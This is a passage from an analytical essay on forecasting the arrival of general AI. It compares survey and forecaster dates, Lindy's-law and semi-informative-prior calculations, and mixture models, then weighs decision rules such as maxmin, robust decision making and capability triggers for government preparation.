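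That distinction affects how to read the best-known survey on the question. For a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 475 people answered questions about the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. That figure doesn't separate people who expected a new paradigm from those who expected additions to the old one, and the survey predates most of the progress that surprised Byrnes.

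### Current dates and their definitions

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2028 to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different things. The earliest date is for what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An Automated Coder needn't be able to do anything else. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the group's timelines as slightly shorter again.

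Around the start of 2026, the Metaculus forecast was November 2033 for a single system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a much more demanding definition. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same condition, is 2047.

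The "if" makes a difference. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year with an even chance is in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's opinion, which is only roughly right.)

The same experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters expect it by 2028. Both groups therefore expect general AI about twenty years after that. They may think a new technique has to be found in those years, or only that "every occupation" is a very high bar, and their medians fit either explanation.

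A participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* gives more direct evidence of how much the dispute about techniques affects forecasts. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to people who doubt present methods, but less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. By comparison, all the news of early 2026 moved Kokotajlo's own median by about a year and a half. The participant is only one, unusually candid person, but his case suggests that someone's opinion of present methods can affect their forecast more than recent test results do.

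Late dates deserve some suspicion because they come from groups that have underestimated recent AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The panel's forecasts have had the same problem. In April and May its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Still, underestimating progress within one technique is poor evidence about how long it takes to find another.

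### Popper's argument and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since anticipating it would mean already knowing it.

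Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a more vivid version, which he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because he has just invented it. Predicting a radically new idea requires describing it, and anyone who can describe it already has the idea.

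The argument is sound, but it applies only to radically new ideas, and many changes in AI weren't of that kind. Neural networks and reinforcement learning were old ideas by the time they succeeded, though the transformer was probably closer to a radically new one.

The argument also leaves room for forecasts that describe what an invention will do without describing how it works. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that had taken four. The panel's definition of general AI is a description of this kind. Forecasters of AI also have a working example, which he lacked. The human brain already does what general AI is supposed to do, so we know that some method exists.

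Forecasters can't work out a date from an invention that doesn't exist yet, because they don't know which materials it needs, how many problems remain, or whether anyone is close. They can only count how often people have found comparable things, as someone can forecast the price of computing without knowing which component will come next. Popper allowed that some social predictions are possible, and his argument leaves open whether a rate of invention will be steady.

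*From AGI to ASI* is more pessimistic than this. It calls predicting true paradigm shifts and their impacts "near impossible", and says that only the scaling of present methods has past data to fit a forecast to. It is hopeless to forecast the impacts without knowing what the new paradigm is, but it might be possible to forecast when it will arrive, which is what Scott Alexander tries to do.

### Lindy's law

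In his Astral Codex Ten post of May 2026, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Suppose we are looking at a technique at a random moment in its life. If it has stood for a years, it will last at least t more only if it is now less than a/(a + t) of the way through. Since every stage of its life is equally likely, that fraction is also the probability:

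P(lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

P(successor within t years) = t / (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so its age, a, is 9. The chance of a comparable successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For something as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. He concludes that people who insist that AI needs a new paradigm should still expect a 25% chance of getting one within three to five years.

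The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough the next one has to match:

| Breakthrough to match | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning, dated from AlexNet (2012) | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42% |
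| Deep learning, as Alexander dates it (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

All the entries come from the same short history. Someone who thinks the missing piece is about as big as the step to reasoning models should expect it almost immediately, while someone who thinks it is as basic as the layered network may not live to see it. The formula provides no way to determine which of them is right.

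The choice of distribution affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. Under Lindy's law, the chance of replacement falls as a technique ages, from about 11% a year for the transformer now to half that in nine years. Alexander also says that the time between advances in a field is usually about constant, because growing numbers of researchers make up for the shortage of easy discoveries. That suggests a constant chance of replacement each year instead. With the same median of nine years, a constant chance gives a 25% probability of a successor within 3.7 years, close to the three years under Lindy's law. The probability reaches 90% after 30 years, compared with 81 years under Lindy's law.

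A larger gap in the argument is that a successor as important as the transformer might not be enough for general AI, just as the transformer wasn't if the critics are right. Suppose two more such breakthroughs are needed, one after the other, each with a constant yearly chance and a median wait of nine years. The chance of getting both is then about 15% within nine years and about 2% within three.

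Even so, Lindy's law is a useful check on extreme confidence. It puts the chance that a technique will be replaced within seven years at one in 1,000 only if the technique has already lasted about 7,000 years. A forecaster with specific evidence can reasonably give a lower probability than the formula does. But *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* also says that we have no idea when someone will solve learning from video, one of the problems it considers essential, and would accept "no idea" as an answer to the whole question. A forecaster with no idea when something will happen can't justify odds of a thousand to one against it happening in the next seven years.

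### Semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, made a more careful estimate of this kind for Open Philanthropy. He called it a semi-informative prior because it uses little more than the date when people began trying to build general AI and how often ambitious research projects succeed. He counted every year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, as a failed trial.

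Davidson also had to choose the chance of success in the very first year. He settled on values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as a central figure, by comparing general AI with other hard scientific goals and with technologies that changed the world. If f is that first chance and n is the number of failures so far, one version of his rule gives:

P(success within t years) = t / (1/f − 1 + n + t)

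This is Lindy's formula with 1/f − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. With 70 real years of failure by 2026, the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%, for the central value of f. It is 5.6% if f is 1 in 100 and 0.9% if f is 1 in 1,000. Without the imaginary years it would be 12.5%, or 53% if the count started with the transformer, as Alexander's does.

So nearly the same formula yields answers from 1% to 53%. Davidson got higher figures when he counted research effort or compute instead of calendar years, because both have grown quickly. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant it as a starting point that leaves out everything specific about current AI. This makes it weak as a forecast, because by 2026 there is a lot of such evidence.

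Davidson measures how long people have failed to build general AI, while Alexander measures how long the current best idea has gone without a rival. Davidson's measure is closer to what a critic of language models needs, since it doesn't assume that the next big idea will be the last one required. But it counts the failures of 1975 and 2025 as equally informative, although researchers in 1975 had no realistic chance of succeeding.

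### A mixture of two forecasts

A forecaster who can't decide whether present methods suffice can combine the two possibilities. If p is the chance that they do:

P(general AI by a given year) = p × P(by then if they suffice) + (1 − p) × P(by then if they don't)

The inputs here are assumptions, chosen to be easy to check. The first is that, if present methods suffice, general AI has the same chance of arriving each year and an even chance of arriving by 2031. The second is that, if they don't, the arrival of the new technique follows Lindy's law, and the technique then takes three more years to develop. The "quick" version applies Lindy's law to the transformer's age, 9 years, and the "slow" version applies it to the 70 years since 1956.

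| p | New technique | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Quick | 17% | 46% | 70% | 2036 |
| 0.5 | Quick | 26% | 56% | 78% | 2034 |
| 0.8 | Quick | 36% | 65% | 87% | 2032 |
| 0.2 | Slow | 10% | 21% | 33% | 2071 |
| 0.5 | Slow | 22% | 40% | 56% | 2040 |
| 0.8 | Slow | 34% | 59% | 78% | 2033 |

The chance by 2030 depends mostly on p. Swapping the quick version for the slow one changes it by at most seven percentage points, because an undiscovered technique is unlikely to be finished within four years. By 2045, the technique's arrival time matters at least as much as p. If p is 0.2, the same swap lowers the chance from 70% to 33%.

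The median, which surveys usually report, is the least robust number in the table, ranging from 2032 to 2071. Doubt about present methods produces a late median only if one also expects a new technique to arrive slowly. Alexander is right about that much, since even a strong sceptic of present methods gets a median of 2036 when assuming that a new technique will arrive quickly.

Every row gives a chance of at least 10% by 2030, but only because of the assumption about present methods. If the chance under present methods reached 50% in 2036 instead of 2031, the figures for 2030 would range from 6% to 21%. Chances in that range still can't be dismissed, though they are too low to plan on.

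Time will resolve some of this uncertainty. Suppose someone starts with p at 0.5 and general AI hasn't arrived by 2035. It was more likely to arrive by then if present methods suffice, so its absence counts against them. Over those nine years, p should fall only modestly, to about 0.32 with the quick version or 0.24 with the slow one.

The model also treats the two routes as separate, but language models that fall short of general ability might still help people find the missing technique. The definition of p is vague, since a transformer with a new kind of memory could count as a present method or a new one. If two people agreed on everything the system will contain, one could still set p at 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

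### Would the old trend resume?

Alexander also makes the bolder claim that the best forecast extends the progress of language models even if they never reach general AI. He argues that laboratories have no reason to risk a new paradigm while the old one still turns computing power into results. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to continue from the same point at the same rate. He doesn't expect another wait like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

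This doesn't fit well with his own use of Lindy's law. If language models stop improving in 2028 and no successor has appeared, the transformer would be 11 years old. The formula would then give a median wait of 11 more years, and only about a 4% chance that the confusion ends within six months. Alexander could answer that laboratories will search much harder once they need to. That is plausible, but it would make the transformer's age weak evidence about the wait, because until then nobody badly needed a replacement. A gap of a few months is likely only if the right proposal already exists and people have neglected it.

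The trends in computing prices, training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index all continued after a change of technique, but at new rates, and the trend in processor clock speeds ended. These cases give some support to the idea that progress continues after a change, but hardly any to the idea that it continues at the same rate.

Byrnes rejects the claim outright because different learning methods turn compute into performance at different rates. Kaplan and colleagues found this in 2020 when they compared transformers with an older kind of network, and *Foom & Doom 1* concludes that the familiar curves will be irrelevant to a new paradigm. He thinks the new technique will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people. Getting from there to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of research. He concedes that technologies with large profits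 at stake rarely advance so suddenly, but his counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented decades earlier.

A commenter on the post replied that a weaker version of the technique would come first. Developers would run it, probably combined with language models, on huge computers, and its results would fit the existing trend or change its slope. Byrnes had compared the new technique to AlphaZero, which needed much more work to reach the level of a skilled player than to go far beyond it. The commenter estimated that going far beyond that level had still taken 30 to 300 times more compute.

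How long a 30- to 300-fold increase in compute takes depends on how much the technique uses at first. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*. If the first version to match a skilled person already fills the largest data centre, the increase will take two and a half to four years at that rate, and forecasters will see it coming. If that version runs on one gaming chip, anyone with a few hundred of them can achieve the increase the same week. The disagreement about the trend is therefore largely about how much compute an undiscovered technique will need, which is the sort of detail MacIntyre's forecaster can't know.

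### When AI does the research

All these base rates come from a period when people did the research. If AI systems take over much of it, years may be the wrong unit for a technique's age, and a forecaster might instead measure age by the effort that has gone into replacing the technique.

Suppose that research effort has grown 20% a year since 2017. Lindy's law, applied to effort, then gives an even chance of a new paradigm by the time researchers have put in as much effort again as in the past nine years. At that growth rate, this would take just over three years. If AI systems made the yearly effort ten times larger, it would take about five months.

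The calculation assumes that each unit of effort produces as much progress as the last, but the history of other fields suggests otherwise. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so the added effort has only kept the rate of progress steady. If AI research gets harder in the same way, calendar time is a better basis for the forecast than effort, and the median stays at nine years.

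AI systems that do research might change this, because their numbers can grow much faster. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes decades, but at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that *From AGI to ASI* estimates, the same money would run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher after about 15 months. The copies would still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way that programming libraries and search engines have, without doing the inventing. If he is right, past rates of discovery remain a fair guide to when the paradigm will be discovered, though not to the speed of what follows. But if AI systems learn to do original research, the discovery could come soon afterward, and its date would then depend on the progress of language models, which forecasters at least have data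 on.

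## Deciding when the forecast may fail

A government can't put off planning for general AI until forecasters agree on whether building it will require a new technique. Suppose a minister can wait, prepare now, or agree on a sign of progress (a trigger) and prepare when it appears. Preparing means hiring people who can test AI systems, securing computer networks and drafting emergency powers.

The table uses hypothetical costs in billions of dollars. If general AI arrives by 2030 and nobody has prepared, the damage is 100. Preparing now costs 20 and reduces the damage to 10. Watching for the trigger costs 5. Preparing in a hurry once it appears costs another 20 and reduces the damage to 25. A later arrival leaves time to prepare under any policy, so the "late" column counts only what the minister spends on watching or on preparing too soon.

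| Policy | Early (by 2030) | Late | Expected cost at a 5% chance of early | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Prepare now | 30 | 20 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Prepare when a trigger is met | 50 | 5 | 7.25 | 16.25 | 27.5 |

### Four ways to choose

The textbook method is to maximise expected value, which here means choosing the option with the lowest expected cost under the best available probability. If the minister trusts a model that gives a 5% chance of an early arrival, he waits. Waiting has the lowest expected cost up to about 9%, the trigger from there to about 43%, and preparing now above that. He only needs to know which of these ranges the probability falls in.

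If two other models give 20% and 50%, he can average all three with equal weights, which gives 25%, and choose the trigger. Cotra averaged her biological anchors this way. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed her result. Averaging protects a forecaster only where she has considered alternatives, and Cotra used a single value for algorithmic progress.

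The minister may have no good basis for the weights. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed a rule for people who hold a whole set of probability distributions, as in imprecise probability. The value of an option f is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution P in the set C:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The decision-maker picks the option with the highest V. If the minister's set runs from 5% to 50%, the least favourable probability for all three policies is 50%, and he prepares now.

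Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following this rule. One condition, aversion to uncertainty, is that a mixture of two equally attractive bets must be at least as attractive as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a $1 bet on blue and a $1 bet on yellow each have an unknown chance of winning, but a mixture of half of each has an expected value of 33 cents whatever the proportions of blue and yellow. The rule also reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, since a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue 0, while a bet on blue-or-yellow is worth 2/3 and a bet on red-or-yellow only 1/3.

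The rule's weakness is that the most alarming model alone can determine the choice. If the minister drops the model that gives 50%, the worst case becomes 20% and he switches from preparing now to the trigger. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts the rule with a stricter one, which prefers an option only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Between 5% and 50%, none of the three policies passes that test against another, so his choice to prepare now rests on caution as well as on the evidence.

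The fourth method, robust decision making, comes from the research organisation RAND. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts test a policy in many plausible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and try to fix it. They often measure failure by regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future. An early RAND study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 simulated futures. All of them reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A policy that combined taxes and subsidies was the most robust.

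In the table, waiting has a regret of 70 if general AI arrives early. The other two policies never have a regret above 20, so a minister who can tolerate 20 can rule out waiting and test those two on harder cases. If general AI arrives early and without warning, the trigger policy costs 105, which is 75 more than preparing now. If it arrives early through an unfamiliar technique, today's preparations may protect against the wrong kind of system, in which case preparing now would cost 120. An obvious fix is to start with whatever would help under any technique, such as hiring testers, and leave the specialised work until the trigger.

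The minister can find that repair without estimating any probabilities, which is an advantage. He still has to decide which futures to test and how much regret to accept, and he can't test a future that nobody has thought of.

The first three methods agree whenever all the models fall within the same range. For example, the mixture of old and new techniques gave a chance of 10% to 36% by 2030, so with these costs the dispute about techniques wouldn't affect the policy. If every model gave less than 9%, those three methods would all lead the minister to wait, but a limit of 20 on regret would still rule out waiting. A well-tested forecast within one technique will often settle which policy to choose, but a range from 5% to 50% won't, so the choice of method then matters as much as the forecast.

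### Reference narratives

Kay and King would rather the minister didn't fill gaps in his knowledge with invented numbers at all. They advise people to ask "what is going on here?" and to answer with a reference narrative, a realistic story of where their present course is taking them. BCG Henderson Institute's *Radical Uncertainty with John Kay* stresses that people should challenge this story as well as develop it. They should then look for plans that work in several futures (robust) and recover from events nobody predicted (resilient). Models can still help, but Kay and King mostly treat them as parables that explain a mechanism without measuring how likely anything is.

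A hospital's reference narrative might be that AI gradually takes over its paperwork while staff keep control of patient records. That narrative would fail if AI agents learned to break into the hospital's network. Offline copies of the records and regular practice at working on paper would limit the damage. The hospital can justify both without forecasting AI, because they would also help after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack.

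Kay and King draw a similar lesson from the 2008 banking crisis, that the resilience of critical systems needs more attention. This advice works best when one cheap precaution protects against many dangers, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Being able to work offline for ten weeks costs far more than for two days, and it is hard to choose between them without some idea of how likely each kind of failure is.

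### Triggers

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of general AI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Language models drafted most of the review's text from outlines provided by RAND's researchers, who then checked and revised the drafts. The drafts had included references to papers that didn't exist, but the researchers say they verified every citation. Earlier work also supports the review's main advice. The review cites Richard Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) and a 2025 article by Matan Chorev and Joel Predd for the point that security officials routinely have to act without knowing how a technology will develop.

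The review suggests abandoning plans that assume a late arrival if AI systems either can complete multi-week software projects by themselves or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Both triggers need a more exact definition. METR's latest 50% horizon was about a working week, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models would reach two weeks in less than four months. If "complete" meant an 80% success rate, the first trigger would come about nine months after that, assuming the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as wide as it was for GPT-5. AI companies have the best data on the second trigger, and Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may not mean faster progress.

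Different policies should have different triggers. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures should depend on tests before release. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measurable, but the laws and offices needed to deliver it take years to set up, so they have to be in place beforehand.

A trigger may come too late if progress speeds up. Suppose preparation takes 18 months and the danger begins when AI systems can do tasks that take people a working month, or 167 hours. If this time horizon doubles every 207 days, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, the minister should start preparing when it reaches about 27 hours. But if it now doubles every four months, he would then have less than 11 months left. To get the full 18 months, he would have needed a trigger of about 7 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February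 2026.

He can therefore set triggers early and accept more false alarms. But he would need to have prepared already for a jump that skips the warning stage, which Byrnes expects from a new technique, because even an early trigger gives no protection against it.

Officials may also ignore a trigger. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because nobody can specify the right threshold and response far in advance. They note that AI systems passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They prefer to use such signs to prompt a reassessment. That is sensible, but the trigger policy does as well as the table shows only if somebody acts. At a 25% chance of early arrival, preparing now is the better choice if the trigger has more than about a 45% chance of failing, whether because it comes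 too late or because officials explain it away.

### Doubt on both sides of a forecast

People often treat doubt about a forecast as a reason not to prepare. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that every particular future for AI is a distant possibility, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien ship 100 miles long on its way to Earth, in which case we would have no idea what it was going to do and would not find that reassuring.

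The same mistake affects forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects to wait 20 years for general AI, with an 80% range from 10 to 40 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, she gives general AI only about a 0.15% chance of arriving by 2030. Then she loses confidence in her model and widens the range to between 4 and 100 years, keeping the median at 20. The chance of arrival by 2030 rises to 10%, and the chance of a wait longer than 40 years rises from 10% to 29%. With the costs in the table, the forecaster's doubts alone would move the minister from waiting to the trigger.

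If her model had given an 80% chance by 2030, the same doubts would probably have lowered the figure. Alexander goes too far when he says total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. Someone who gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and also a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 would be certain that it won't arrive in the ten years between.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo reads Cowen more charitably, as saying that our civilisation depends on optimism about this kind of uncertainty. On that reading, Cowen proposes nearly the opposite of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A minister who judged each policy by its best case would wait, because waiting does no harm if general AI arrives late. Such optimism has probably served society well with most inventions, but it works only if society can recover when the optimists are wrong.

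The opposite danger is that officials will rely on a number that has no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify a probability of extinction, but they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and as a possible help to private decision-makers. They hold governments to a higher standard. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and shouldn't base the restriction on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would mostly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models.

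Capability forecasts usually have better evidence, and the minister only needs to show that the chance of an early arrival is above 9%. But that threshold depends on costs that are just as disputable. If an unprepared arrival cost 1,000 instead of 100, with the other figures unchanged, the trigger would beat waiting at any probability above about 0.5%. Sarma and colleagues note that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, while the costs of too much caution, such as research left undone, are hard to count. The minister should therefore publish his assumed costs along with the probability, so opponents can see which figures they reject. He also needs much less certainty to hire testers than to ban a product.

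### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of fast AI progress attracts money and talented people, which helps bring that progress about. Economists call this effect of a forecast on what it predicts "reflexivity". Moore's law worked the same way once the chip industry made it a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1996 remark that Sarma and colleagues quote.

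Warnings can work the other way, by leading to rules that slow development. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 50% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lower the real chance by 5 points. A forecaster who announces 50% lowers the chance to 25%, making her forecast wrong because people believed it. One third is the only forecast that would still be correct after she published it.

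The minister's policy can also change the chance of early arrival. If that chance is 40%, the expected cost is 23 for the trigger and 24 for preparing now. But if preparing now includes safety rules that lower the chance to 20%, its expected cost falls to 22 and it becomes the better choice. He can't see this effect from a single forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

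Reflexivity also makes AI trends less secure than they look. Spending on compute has grown partly because investors expect more capable systems. If investors lost that expectation, spending could fall and progress could slow even though the technique still worked, and the forecaster could not have predicted this from past data on compute.
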